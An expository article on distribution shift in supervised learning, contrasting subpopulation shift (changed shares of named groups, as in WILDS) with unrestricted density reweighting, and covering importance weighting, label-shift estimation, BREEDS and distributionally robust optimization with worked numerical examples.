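# Subpopulation shift and general density distortion: two kinds of distribution shift, and which of them the WILDS benchmark tests

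## Distribution shift described as a change of weights

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples so that it can predict the labels of new ones. Standard theory covers new examples that come from the same distribution as the training examples. Distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions, and it often makes the model less accurate. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where the training data came from, and 61% in Maryland.

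Many distribution shifts change only how common each kind of data is. These kinds may be recorded categories, such as classes, demographic groups or hospitals, or they may be unnamed regions of the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten real-world datasets, from tissue slides to satellite images, into a benchmark of shifts that lower accuracy in practice. Each dataset records a source or category for every data point, and its test set contains sources missing from the training set, the same sources in different proportions, or both.

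### Photographs by day and by night

Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs in photographs from a garden camera. Each data point consists of a photograph x and its label y. The possible labels, cat and dog, are the classes. An attribute is some other property of the photograph, here whether it was taken by day or at night. A group, or subpopulation, is a named subset of the data. It can be defined by an attribute alone, such as all photographs taken at night, or by a class and an attribute together, such as cats at night. Koh and colleagues use "domain" for a recorded source or category of data, so with several cameras, each camera would be a domain. Domains often serve as groups.

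The training distribution gives each pair a density p(x, y), which measures how much probability lies at and around that pair. The test distribution has its own density, q(x, y). Suppose 90% of the training photographs were taken during the day, while the test photographs are half day and half night. On new photographs, the model's error rate is 4% by day and 30% by night. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.6% on the training mix and 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 30 = 17% on the test mix, even though the model and the animals are the same.

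Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), does little to prevent this. It picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples, where the loss measures how bad a prediction is. Every example counts equally, so night photographs supply a tenth of the terms in the average, and a model that does badly on them can still have a low average loss. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) shows that for a fixed model this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new data from the same distribution. When the distribution of inputs shifts, the average becomes a biased estimate of the expected loss on the new data.

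Average accuracy also depends on the mix. It is 93.4% on the training mix and 83% on the test mix. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the named group where the model does worst, is 70% on both. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that minimizing the worst error over all possible mixtures of groups is the same as minimizing the error of the worst group, because an average of group errors cannot exceed the largest of them. So 70% is the lowest accuracy that any mix of day and night can produce, provided the photographs within each group stay the same. Gaps between groups can be large in real data too. On the WILDS land-use task, which asks for the type of building or land in a satellite image, Koh and colleagues report 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa.

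### The density ratio, and where it stops working

The density ratio divides the test density by the training density:

w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y)

It measures how much more or less common a data point has become. In the example, w is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, for every day photograph and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for every night photograph. Write L(x, y) for the model's loss on a data point. Multiplying and dividing by p gives

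test error = Σ q(x, y) · L(x, y) = Σ p(x, y) · w(x, y) · L(x, y)

with integrals in place of sums for continuous data. The right-hand side is the training error averaged with the weights w, and here it comes to 0.9 × 0.56 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 × 30, which is again 17%. Statisticians have long used this identity, under the name importance sampling, to compute averages under one distribution from samples of another. In machine learning it means that labelled training data can stand in for labelled test data, as long as the weights are right.

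The identity holds on one condition, that the test distribution puts probability only where the training distribution also puts some. The part of the data space where a distribution puts any probability is called its support. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define this formally by saying that a point belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, take the support to be the set where the density is above zero. They prove that if the training support covers the test support, the weighted training loss equals the test loss for every classifier. They also prove that if some of the test distribution lies outside the training support, the weighted training loss is lower than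 the test loss by exactly the loss on the part outside.

Imagine that the training set has no night photographs at all. Every day photograph then gets the weight 0.5 / 1, and the weighted training error is 2%. The true test error is still 17% if the model errs on 30% of night photographs. The other 15 points come from photographs that have no counterpart in training, so no choice of weights can recover them. (The proof assumes a loss that is always above zero, such as cross-entropy. With a plain count of mistakes, a model could be right on all the unseen photographs by luck, and the gap would vanish.)

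A wrong error estimate can still lead to a good classifier. Fang and colleagues drew synthetic points from four squares in a grid and trained the classifier on points from only the left two. Importance weighting still did well on one such problem but failed completely on another. They think test data outside the training support are now the more common case because data collection is biased, for instance when a class has several subclasses and the training set lacks some of them.

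Weighting can be unreliable even when the training distribution covers the whole test distribution. If one in a thousand training photographs was taken at night and half the test photographs were, each night photograph gets a weight of 500, and a handful of photographs determines the result. Kimura and Hino describe weighted training as unbiased but numerically unstable in small samples. Two common repairs accept some bias in exchange for stability. One raises w to a power λ between 0 and 1. The other divides q by the blend (1 − λ)p + λq instead of by p, which caps the weight at 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, the weight of 500 falls to about 22 under the first repair and to about 2 under the second. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing theory assumes that the ratio is either bounded or known exactly, and both assumptions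 frequently fail in practice.

### Weights for classes, for groups and for single data points

Kinds of shift differ in how freely w may vary. In the most restricted case, w depends only on the class, so all cats share one weight and all dogs share another. If w depends on the group, it can also differ between cats by day and cats by night. In the general case, it can differ from one data point to the next.

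In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) write the group version as w(z) = q(z) / p(z), where z is the category of a data point, and assume that the distribution of data within each category stays the same. The user chooses the categories, which may be classes, subcategories such as the three types of flu within the label "flu", or the times and places of data collection. In the general version, each data point can have its own weight.

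These choices are nested. Class weights are group weights that are equal across all the groups of a class, and group weights are general weights that are constant within each group. Class weights are a special case of group weights only if each group falls within a single class. If the groups were just day and night, for example, group weights could not double the share of cats within each. Because the weights must average to one over the training data, two classes leave one weight free, four groups leave three, and ten thousand individually weighted photographs leave 9,999.

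The extra freedom of a general weight matters because a group's average error can hide large differences within the group. Suppose a quarter of the night photographs show rain, and the model errs on 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The night error is still 30% and the worst-group accuracy still 70%, but accuracy on a test set of only rainy nights would be 10%. Producing that test set takes a general weight, because reweighting day and night doesn't change the share of night photographs that show rain.

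If someone had recorded the rain, the same change would be a group shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives a real example from marine ecology. Researchers estimate the shares of plankton types from pictures, and they merge many species into broad classes. When one species blooms, its broad class grows and the make-up of that class changes too. If the species were labelled, this would be an ordinary change in class shares. González et al. concede that any distribution can technically be written as a mixture of possibly infinitely many bell curves, so every shift could be described as a change in the shares of something. To keep the distinction useful, they require a limited set of real subpopulations.

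"General density distortion" is a descriptive phrase for the unrestricted case and not a settled term. The literature uses several names for what it covers:

- covariate shift, if the weights depend on the input alone;
- density-ratio shift or joint shift, if they may depend on the label as well;
- adversarial reweighting, if an imagined opponent picks the weights to make the loss as large as possible, as in distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains against the worst distribution in a chosen set.

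Yang and colleagues define subpopulation shift broadly enough to include attributes that never occur in training. Koh and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which every test domain also appears in training and only the domains' shares change. They treat performance on wholly new domains as a separate task, domain generalization. Group weights require the narrower definition, because a group's weight is its test share divided by its training share, which is undefined when the training share is zero.

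### Changes in the inputs, in the labels and in the rule between them

Shifts can also be sorted using the two factorizations of the joint density, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y). The label rule is p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. The table lists the resulting definitions alongside the group and general cases. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) presents four of them in a similar way.

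| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | how common each input is | the label rule | q(x) / p(x) |
| Label shift | class shares | the inputs within each class | q(y) / p(y) |
| Subpopulation shift | group shares | the data within each group | test share / training share of the group |
| Changed label rule (concept shift) | labels for the same input | how common each input is | ratio of the two label rules at x |
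| General density distortion | any of these | nothing in advance | q(x, y) / p(x, y) |

Under covariate shift, for example, two hospitals may treat patients of different ages, but the same symptoms point to the same disease in both. Under label shift, a disease may become more common, for instance, while its symptoms stay the same. Michel illustrates a change in the label rule with slurs that minorities have reclaimed. The same comment can be abusive from one speaker and harmless from another, so its label can change with the community that produced the data.

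Mixed cases fit the group row. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) considers a disease whose frequency changes differently in different age brackets, while the symptoms for a given disease and age bracket stay the same. Each combination of disease and age bracket is then a group with its own weight.

Support matters for the label rule too. Chen and Xia point out that a conditional probability is arbitrary wherever the training distribution puts no probability, so we can't say whether the rule has changed there. If training included no night photographs, for example, there is no training rule for them to compare with. Cai and colleagues therefore compare label rules only on a shared distribution of inputs, with density proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is high only where both densities are high. They then split the loss of accuracy into a part from familiar but harder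 inputs, a part from changed labels on the shared inputs, and a part from inputs that were rare or absent in training. Reweighting the training data may be enough for the harder inputs, whereas changed labels may require new labels or additional input features, and rare or absent inputs call for more examples of that kind.

### Class weights and overlapping classes

It is tempting to treat a change in class shares as merely a change in which inputs turn up. That is correct only when the input determines the label. Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives the new label rule as

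q(y|x) = w(y) · p(y|x) / Σ w(y′) · p(y′|x)

where the sum runs over all classes y′. If every photograph is unmistakably a cat or a dog, p(y|x) is always 0 or 1 and the formula returns it unchanged. Now take a blurred shape that was a cat in half of all such training photographs. Let the share of cats rise from 50% to 80%, so that w is 1.6 for cats and 0.4 for dogs. The same blur is now a cat with probability 0.8. Nobody has redefined "cat", yet p(y|x) has changed, and a model that reports probabilities has to be recalibrated, which takes an estimate of the new class shares.

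González and colleagues give an example with two classes, each spread evenly over its own interval of a line. Changing the class shares changes how common each input is but not the rule that assigns labels to inputs, so the shift is both a label shift and a covariate shift. They remove the ambiguity by reserving "covariate shift" for cases where the distribution of inputs within a class also changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) accepts the overlap and recommends label-shift methods for it, because labels are usually much simpler than inputs.

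Changing the proportion of day to night photographs is a covariate shift even if some photographs could show either a cat or a dog, because the time of day is visible in the photograph, so the weight w depends on x alone. Changing the proportion of cats to dogs among the night photographs is a covariate shift only if the animal can be identified with certainty from every night photograph.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), on methods that attach sets of plausible labels to predictions, handles covariate and label shift almost identically, except that under label shift the weight of a test point depends on its label, which the user does not know. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that data cannot show which of the two shifts has happened when the test set has no labels. The choice between them has to rest on outside knowledge,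 such as the fact that diseases cause symptoms and not the reverse. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) studies a model that seemed to avoid this choice, in which w is a function of the input times a function of the label. Covariate shift and label shift are the special cases where one of the two functions is constant.

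## Subpopulation shift: changing the shares of classes and named groups

The simplest groups are the classes themselves, with weights w(y) = q(y) / p(y) under label shift. The training labels give p(y), the old class shares. New data usually arrive without labels, so reweighting first requires another way to estimate q(y), the new class shares.

### Estimating new class shares without labels

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays. In the training data 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5%. Since the model hasn't changed, the patients must be different. But 5% is probably not the new rate of pneumonia, because the model misses some cases and raises some false alarms. Lipton and colleagues suspect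 that the real rate is higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to classify uncertain cases as healthy.

The correction relies on error rates measured on labelled data. Take a classifier that flags 90% of positives and 10% of negatives and that learned from equal numbers of both. On new, unlabelled data it flags 26% of cases. If s is the new share of positives, then

0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.26

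and s = 0.2. The weights are 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for positives and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for negatives. One can use them to retrain the classifier or to adjust its probabilities by Bayes' rule. A case that had a 50% probability of being positive now has 20%.

With k classes there are k such equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of training cases that belong to class j and that the classifier puts in class i. Let μ list the shares of new cases that it puts in each class. Then

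C w = μ, so w = C⁻¹ μ

In the example, the rows of C are (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45), and μ is (0.26, 0.74). Lipton and colleagues call this method Black Box Shift Estimation because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966, in work on comparing screening tests.

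The method makes three assumptions. The distribution of inputs within each class must stay the same, so that the old error rates still apply. Every class in the new data must appear in the training data. And C must be invertible, which with two classes means that the classifier flags positives and negatives at different rates.

A classifier that barely meets the last condition gives very noisy estimates. In the example, solving for s means dividing by the gap between the two flag rates, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With 100 new cases, the standard error of s is about 5 percentage points from sampling those cases alone. If the classifier flagged 60% of positives and 40% of negatives, the gap would be 0.2 and the standard error about 25 points. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove also grows as C gets closer to being non-invertible, and it grows with the size of the true weights. They therefore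 recommend labeling equal numbers of each class when it is possible to choose what to label and nothing is known about the future shares.

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, built sets of plausible labels that should contain the true label 90% of the time. When they treated the estimated weights as exact, with 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases, the sets fell clearly short of that rate. To correct this, they put a confidence interval around every entry of C and μ and keep all the weights compatible with those intervals, which gives a range for each weight.

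The main alternative to the confusion matrix is expectation-maximization, which estimates the class shares that make the new data most likely. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that in earlier comparisons it did significantly better than confusion-matrix methods when the classifier's probabilities were calibrated first. It still assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

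### When the mix inside a class changes

Suppose that 20% of new cases are still positive, but the classifier now flags only 60% of them. The overall flag rate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 20%. Anyone who still uses the old 90% will solve 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.20 and get s = 12.5%. This estimate is more than a third too low, and collecting more data won't correct it.

This can happen even if each type of case looks the same as before. Say the positives consist of severe cases, which the classifier always flags, and mild cases, which it flags half the time. In training, 80% of positives were severe, so the classifier flagged 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of them. If only 20% of the new positives are severe, it flags 60%. The correction fails because it gives every positive the same weight, even though severe cases now make up a smaller share of the positives.

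The failure can also hide a shift completely. If positives rose from 50% to 80% of cases while their make-up changed in the same way, the flag rate would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 50%, the same as in training, and the estimated shift would be zero. Lipton and colleagues prove that unchanged outputs imply unchanged class shares if the inputs within each class stay the same, which is not true here. They suggest also checking the inputs, by reweighting the training inputs with the estimated weights and testing statistically whether they match the new inputs. In the example with the 12.5% estimate, severe cases would make up 10% of the reweighted training data but 4% of the new data. With enough data, the test could detect this difference if severity is visible in the inputs.

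Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect, which Ransohoff and Feinstein first described in 1978. Textbook corrections treat a test's sensitivity, the share of positives it flags, as a fixed property of the test. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* argues that sensitivity varies with the prevalence and distribution of disease except under conditions that rarely hold. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* names the severity of the disease and the presence of other illnesses as causes of this variation, and gives evidence from tissue examinations for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients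 without them.

In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) raise the same doubt about COVID-19. The treatments, the ages of the infected and the virus all changed along with the share of people testing positive. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) gives the example of hospitals with different equipment. Both papers therefore study "relaxed label shift", in which class shares can change freely but the distribution within each class can move by at most a small distance ε. Garg and colleagues concede that a small ε is hard to verify with finite data.

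Garg and colleagues tested how much the broken assumption matters, using 14 datasets whose inputs differ between sources, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. They also varied the class shares, which gave 560 pairs of training and test distributions. When the class shares shifted severely, most popular methods for adapting a model to unlabelled test data did worse than no adaptation. The researchers then balanced the classes during training and reweighted the resulting classifier by the estimated class shares. This often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when the shifts were large. An estimate of class shares can therefore be useful even when its central assumption is false, though its quality depended on how the inputs within the classes had changed.

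Ber and Haramaty (2020), in *Domain Adaptation in Highly Imbalanced and Overlapping Datasets*, address the changing mix directly. They divide the inputs into regions and estimate the class shares separately in each. This is exact if, within a region, the density of each class changes by a constant factor:

q(x|y) / p(x|y) = λ for all x in the region

where λ may differ between classes and between regions. The condition holds if each class consists of separate subclasses, only the proportions of the subclasses change, and the regions line up with them. Ber and Haramaty's example is upper respiratory infections, some of which sit in the nasal passages and others in the throat, in proportions that vary between populations and over time.

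They tested this on Israeli medical records covering eight respiratory conditions. To create a shift, they removed training cases at rates that depended on the condition and on three symptoms. The error in the estimated changes in shares was 0.31 without correction, 0.18 with the best single correction, and 0.12 with corrections in five separate regions. The model's top three guesses included the right condition for 83% of new patients, compared with 79% without correction and 87% on data like the training data. The number of regions is a compromise, because small regions contain few cases and the classifier's outputs within them are too uniform to tell the classes apart. Since the experimenters built the shift from a few prominent symptoms, the result is weak evidence about how the method handles changes that a rough division of the inputs would miss.

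### Mixtures of named groups

If someone has recorded which cases are severe, there is no need to search for regions. Severe positives, mild positives and negatives become three groups. Their shares are 40%, 10% and 50% in training and 4%, 16% and 80% in the new data, so their weights are 0.1, 1.6 and 1.6. In general,

training distribution = Σ p_g P_g

test distribution = Σ q_g P_g

where P_g is the distribution of inputs and labels within group g, and p_g and q_g are the group's shares in training and testing. Koh and colleagues write the WILDS problems this way with domains as groups. Yang and colleagues use the same formula for groups defined by attributes, classes or both.

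The important assumption is that P_g is the same in both lines. For the mild cases, this means new patients are like random draws from the old population of mild patients, with the same mix of ages, symptoms and scanners. One can then measure the model's error e_g once in each group and compute its error on any mixture as Σ q_g e_g. This calculation is no longer valid if something unrecorded changes inside a group, like the share of rainy nights in the garden-camera example. Narrower groups make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer examples in each.

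Estimating group shares without labels requires a more informative classifier than estimating class shares. In the severity example, a flag rate of 20% gives one equation with two unknowns, so the share of positives could be anywhere from about 11% (all severe) to 25% (all mild). A classifier whose outputs also separated severe from mild cases would provide the second equation. Methods such as Group DRO, which trains for the worst group, don't need the estimate because they prepare the model for any mixture of groups.

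Changing the shares can also change which features are useful for prediction. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives an example with a label Y and a feature S that both take the values −1 and +1. S always equals Y in the first group and −Y in the second. If the first group makes up a share ρ of the data, and both labels are equally common in each group, the correlation between S and Y is 2ρ − 1. At ρ = 0.9 the correlation is 0.8, and guessing the label from S alone is right 90% of the time. At ρ = 0.5 the correlation is zero and the same guess is right only 50% of the time, even though neither group has changed. The paper also proves that, for a model that minimizes the average loss, the second group's loss minus the first group's never decreases as ρ rises above one half.

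In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that some unequal training mixtures work about as well as the obvious remedy, equal shares of every group. They analyse four groups, formed by two classes and an attribute that may be correlated with them, and assume that the features are normally distributed. For each of 49³ (about 118,000) training mixtures, they calculate how accurate the best linear classifier for that mixture would be on a balanced test set. Equal shares give 92.1%, and the top tenth of mixtures, including some that are far from balanced, all reach about 91.8% or more. In their experiments on images and text, several mixtures also did about as well as equal shares, which is useful to know when examples of a rare group are expensive.

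### Four types of shift in classes and attributes

"The group shares changed" covers several different problems. To separate them, Yang and colleagues treat an input x as a combination of core features, which identify the class in any setting, and attributes a, such as the background or the time of day. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y|x) = [p(x_core|y) / p(x_core)] · [p(a|y, x_core) / p(a|x_core)] · p(y)

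The first factor measures how strongly the core features indicate class y, and Yang and colleagues assume it stays the same. The second compares how common the attribute is in class y with how common it is overall, among examples with the same core features. The third is the share of examples in class y.

Suppose a blurred photo taken at night shows an animal whose shape fits cats and dogs equally well. The two classes are equally common, but 90% of the training cats and only 10% of the training dogs were photographed at night. For "cat", the second factor is then 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and the probability of a cat is 1 × 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the test set has equally many cats and dogs at night, the second factor is 1 and the correct probability is 0.5. A model that learned the training probabilities will be far too confident that the animal is a cat.

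That is a spurious correlation, the first of four basic types. The table gives an example of each from Yang and colleagues' benchmark.

| Type | What is true in training but not in testing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute tends to occur with one class | Waterbirds: water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. The largest group has 73% of the training images and the smallest 1.2% |
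| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are much rarer than others | MIMIC-CXR: chest X-rays with six attribute values. The groups range from 22.6% to 2.6% |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are much rarer than others | MIMICNotes: predicting death from clinical notes. The groups range from 51.8% to 4.2% |
| Attribute generalization | Some attribute values are missing altogether | Living17: the test images show kinds of animal that are absent from training, within the same broad classes |

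Real datasets often combine several types, and Waterbirds has the first three, so Yang and colleagues measure each type separately. For spurious correlation they use the mutual information between attribute and class, scaled so that 0 means unrelated and 1 means each determines the other. For the two kinds of imbalance they use entropy, scaled so that 1 means equal shares. They record attribute generalization as simply present or absent. They then label each dataset by its dominant type, which matters because the training methods they compared helped with some types and not others.

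Attribute imbalance fits the formula less well than the other types. If night photographs are equally rare among cats and among dogs with the same core features, the second factor is 1 by day and by night, and the correct probabilities are the same in training and testing. The second factor, to which Yang and colleagues attribute the harm, can therefore explain it only if the attribute is rarer in one class than in the other. When it is equally rare in both, a better explanation is that night photographs carry little weight in ordinary training.

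Attribute generalization differs from the other types because group weights are undefined for the missing groups. Researchers disagree about whether to call it subpopulation shift.

### BREEDS and the second meaning of the term

In WILDS, "subpopulation shift" covers only domains seen in training. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, use the term for almost the opposite case, where none of the test subpopulations appear in training. They ask, for example, whether a model that has learned "dog" from poodles and terriers will recognise a Dalmatian. They acknowledge that earlier work mostly studied changes in how well each subpopulation is represented, and present their version as a less studied form of the same problem.

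BREEDS builds its tests from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. It merges similar classes into broad ones, so that the original labels become subclass labels. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, but WordNet groups words in ways that don't suit pictures. For instance, it puts "umbrella" and "roof" together as coverings, and its branch for dogs is 25 times larger than its branch for cats. Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that classes on the same level are about equally specific and classes in the same branch look alike.

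After that the procedure is automatic. It takes the broad classes at a chosen level of the hierarchy, draws the same number of subclasses for each, and randomly splits these subclasses between training and testing. The model has to predict only the broad class. Santurkar and colleagues made four tasks this way, from Living-17, which has 17 classes of living things with four subclasses each, to Entity-13, which has 13 very broad classes, such as "mammal" and "appliance", with 20 subclasses each.

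They also tested people to check that the tasks were fair. Annotators saw training images from two unnamed broad classes, then sorted new images into the two classes. Their accuracy dropped only slightly when the new images came from unseen subclasses, and on two of the four tasks the drop was within the margin of error.

The image classifiers of 2020 did much worse, with accuracy falling by more than 30% in most cases. On the two-class version of the task, the best network was clearly more accurate than the annotators on familiar subclasses but less accurate on unseen ones. Networks that were initially more accurate also kept a larger fraction of their accuracy. Retraining only the last layer on images of the new subclasses recovered part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the networks had already learned many of the features they needed. Santurkar and colleagues also tried training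 on distorted, noisy or restyled images, but none of these methods raised the fraction of accuracy kept by more than a few percentage points.

These figures are for networks trained only on the chosen subclasses. A current model pretrained on a large image collection has very likely seen Dalmatians, so the same test would no longer measure how well it handles an unseen subclass.

Later work adopted both meanings. Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, credit BREEDS with introducing the problem and require that training and test subpopulations do not overlap. In their example, a model learns "small vehicle" from golf carts and race cars and then has to classify coupes and sedans. They raised accuracy on BREEDS tasks by up to 3% by teaching networks the class hierarchy as well as the classes. Pan and colleagues,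 by contrast, define subpopulation shift as a difference in subgroup proportions. A method's success with new groups, which BREEDS tests, is therefore no evidence that it copes with changed proportions of familiar groups, or the reverse.

The distinction between the two meanings is less clear when a group is present in training but extremely rare, a case that Koh and colleagues mention as hard to classify. For example, a group that makes up one of 100,000 training photographs and a tenth of the test set meets the WILDS definition, but reweighting the training data to match the test set would give that single photograph a weight of 10,000.

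## General density distortion: changing the weight of any region

Changing the weights of named groups can only represent shifts between groups that someone has recorded. When a shift can change the weight of any region, nobody can list the possible test distributions in advance. Researchers therefore ask how badly a model could do on any distribution close enough to the training distribution. The answer depends heavily on which distributions count as close enough.

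### A game with a budget

Hu and colleagues describe the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner picks a model. The adversary then picks a weight w(x, y) for every data point so as to make the weighted loss as large as possible. The learner wants the model for which this worst loss is smallest:

minimize over models the maximum over w of Σ p(x, y) · w(x, y) · L(x, y)

Since w is a density ratio, the weights still average to one and can't bring in data that were absent from training.

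With no further rule, the adversary would put all the weight on the single worst data point. A budget prevents this. The standard budget is an f-divergence:

Σ p(x, y) · f(w(x, y)) ≤ δ

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is zero if every weight stays at 1, and it grows as the weights spread out. The Pearson divergence uses f(w) = (w − 1)², so keeping it small limits the variance of the weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses f(w) = w log w.

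Enlarging a rare group produces a large f-divergence. Raising a group's share from 10% to 20% gives a Pearson divergence of about 0.11. Raising a share by the same ten points, from 1% to 11%, gives about 1.01, because each member of the group gets a weight of 11 instead of 2.

A simpler budget limits the size of each weight, so that no point's weight may exceed 1/a. The adversary then does best by giving the full weight of 1/a to the share a of the data with the highest losses, and zero to everything else. The worst-case loss is the average loss on that worst subset. In finance, this quantity is known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that it is a limiting case of the f-divergence budget, and that it covers every subpopulation, named or not, that makes up at least a share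 a of the training distribution. One can compute it without searching through subsets:

CVaR = minimum over η of [ η + (1/a) · average of max(L − η, 0) ]

The best η is the loss that separates the worst share a from the rest. The formula replaces the adversary with a single extra number, which the learner can optimize together with the model.

### Four cells and several adversaries

Return to the garden camera with new numbers, and let class A be cats and class B dogs. Class and time of day together define four cells:

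| Cell | Share of photographs | Error rate | Mistakes as a share of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-day | 45% | 2% | 0.9% |
| A-night | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| B-day | 40% | 4% | 1.6% |
| B-night | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |

The average error is the sum of the last column, 6.5%. An adversary who can change only the class shares can raise it only slightly, to at most 7.2%, because any mixture of the classes has an error between 5.8% (class A) and 7.2% (class B). If the adversary can change the shares of day and night instead, the error can rise to 26.7%, the rate for night photographs. If the adversary can change the shares of all four cells, the error can rise to 40%, the rate for A-night.

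If the adversary can pick any 15% of the photographs, regardless of cell, it can include every mistake, because the mistakes make up only 6.5% of the photographs. The error on this subset is then 6.5 / 15 = 43.3%. The rest of the subset consists of photographs the model got right, and no common feature defines the subset as a whole.

Suppose instead that the adversary knows which cell a photograph belongs to but not whether the model classified it correctly. With the same limit of 15%, it does best by choosing all of A-night (5%) and then all of B-night (10%). Together these are the night group, so the error is again 26.7%. The difference of nearly 17 points between the two adversaries comes entirely from knowing the individual mistakes.

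The calculation works for any model if each prediction is simply right or wrong. Let R be the average error. If R is at most a, all the mistakes fit into the worst subset and make up R/a of it. If R is larger than a, the adversary can fill the whole subset with mistakes. So

worst-case error = min(1, R/a)

The formula contains nothing about where the mistakes are. This matters when choosing between models. Take a second model with error rates of 1%, 60%, 2.5% and 15% in the same four cells:

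| Test data | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 6.5% | 5.95% |
| Worst class | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| Night photographs | 26.7% | 30% |
| Worst cell | 40% | 60% |
| Worst 15%, chosen from all photographs | 43.3% | 39.7% |

The second model does better under arbitrary reweighting because it makes fewer mistakes overall, although it misclassifies most cats at night. The worst subset is different for each model, because it is made of that model's own mistakes, so the last row doesn't compare the two models on the same test set.

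Arbitrary reweighting still gives a valid upper limit on the error of every sufficiently large group, even if nobody knows who belongs to which group. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that if a is the share of the smallest group, the CVaR is at least as high as the loss on the worst group. However, the limit can be too loose to be useful. In the example, the smallest cell has a share of 5%. The first model's overall error is 6.5%, so the worst 5% of the data can consist entirely of errors. This makes the worst-case error 100%, while the error in the worst cell is 40%.

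Zhai and colleagues also give a Pearson budget large enough to cover any group of a given size. For a group with a 15% share, the weights may have a variance of up to (1/0.15 − 1)², or about 32. With that budget, the worst-case error is 100% for every model with an average error above about 3%, so both models in the example would get the same score, which is useless for comparing them.

### The theorems of Hu and colleagues

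The ranking in the example follows from the first theorem of Hu and colleagues, which applies to right-or-wrong scoring with any f-divergence budget. As long as the worst-case error is below 100%, one model has a lower worst-case error than another exactly when it has a lower average error. If a model's worst-case error is 100%, so is that of every model with an equal or higher average error. The theorem requires no assumptions about the model or the data, and it also holds for error rates measured on a finite sample.

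The proof starts with any weights the adversary might choose, then replaces the weights on all mistakes with their average and does the same for the correct predictions. The weighted error stays the same, and the f-divergence can't increase, because f is convex. So the adversary needs only two weights, one for mistakes and one for correct predictions, and their best values depend only on the number of mistakes. The rest of the proof shows that the worst-case error increases with that number.

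Worst-case error therefore doesn't help in choosing a model's settings. The regularization strength with the lowest worst-case error is also the one with the lowest average error.

Training rarely uses right-or-wrong scoring, because counting mistakes gives an optimizer no slope to follow. It uses a continuous substitute, such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the prediction is. The second theorem covers a broad class of these substitutes. It assumes that the learner can choose any function at all and knows the training distribution exactly. Then the game leads back to the Bayes classifier for the training distribution, which predicts the most probable label for each input. (Strictly, every solution agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever the adversary leaves some weight, and at least one solution agrees with it everywhere.)

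The argument is by contradiction. Suppose 60% of the training photographs with a certain blur show a cat, but the learner's solution labels the blur a dog. This can be a solution only if dogs outweigh cats among these photographs after reweighting, so the adversary must have given the dogs higher weights than the cats. But the model classifies the dogs correctly and the cats incorrectly, so the adversary could have raised the loss by moving some weight from dogs to cats. The adversary's weights were therefore not the worst possible ones.

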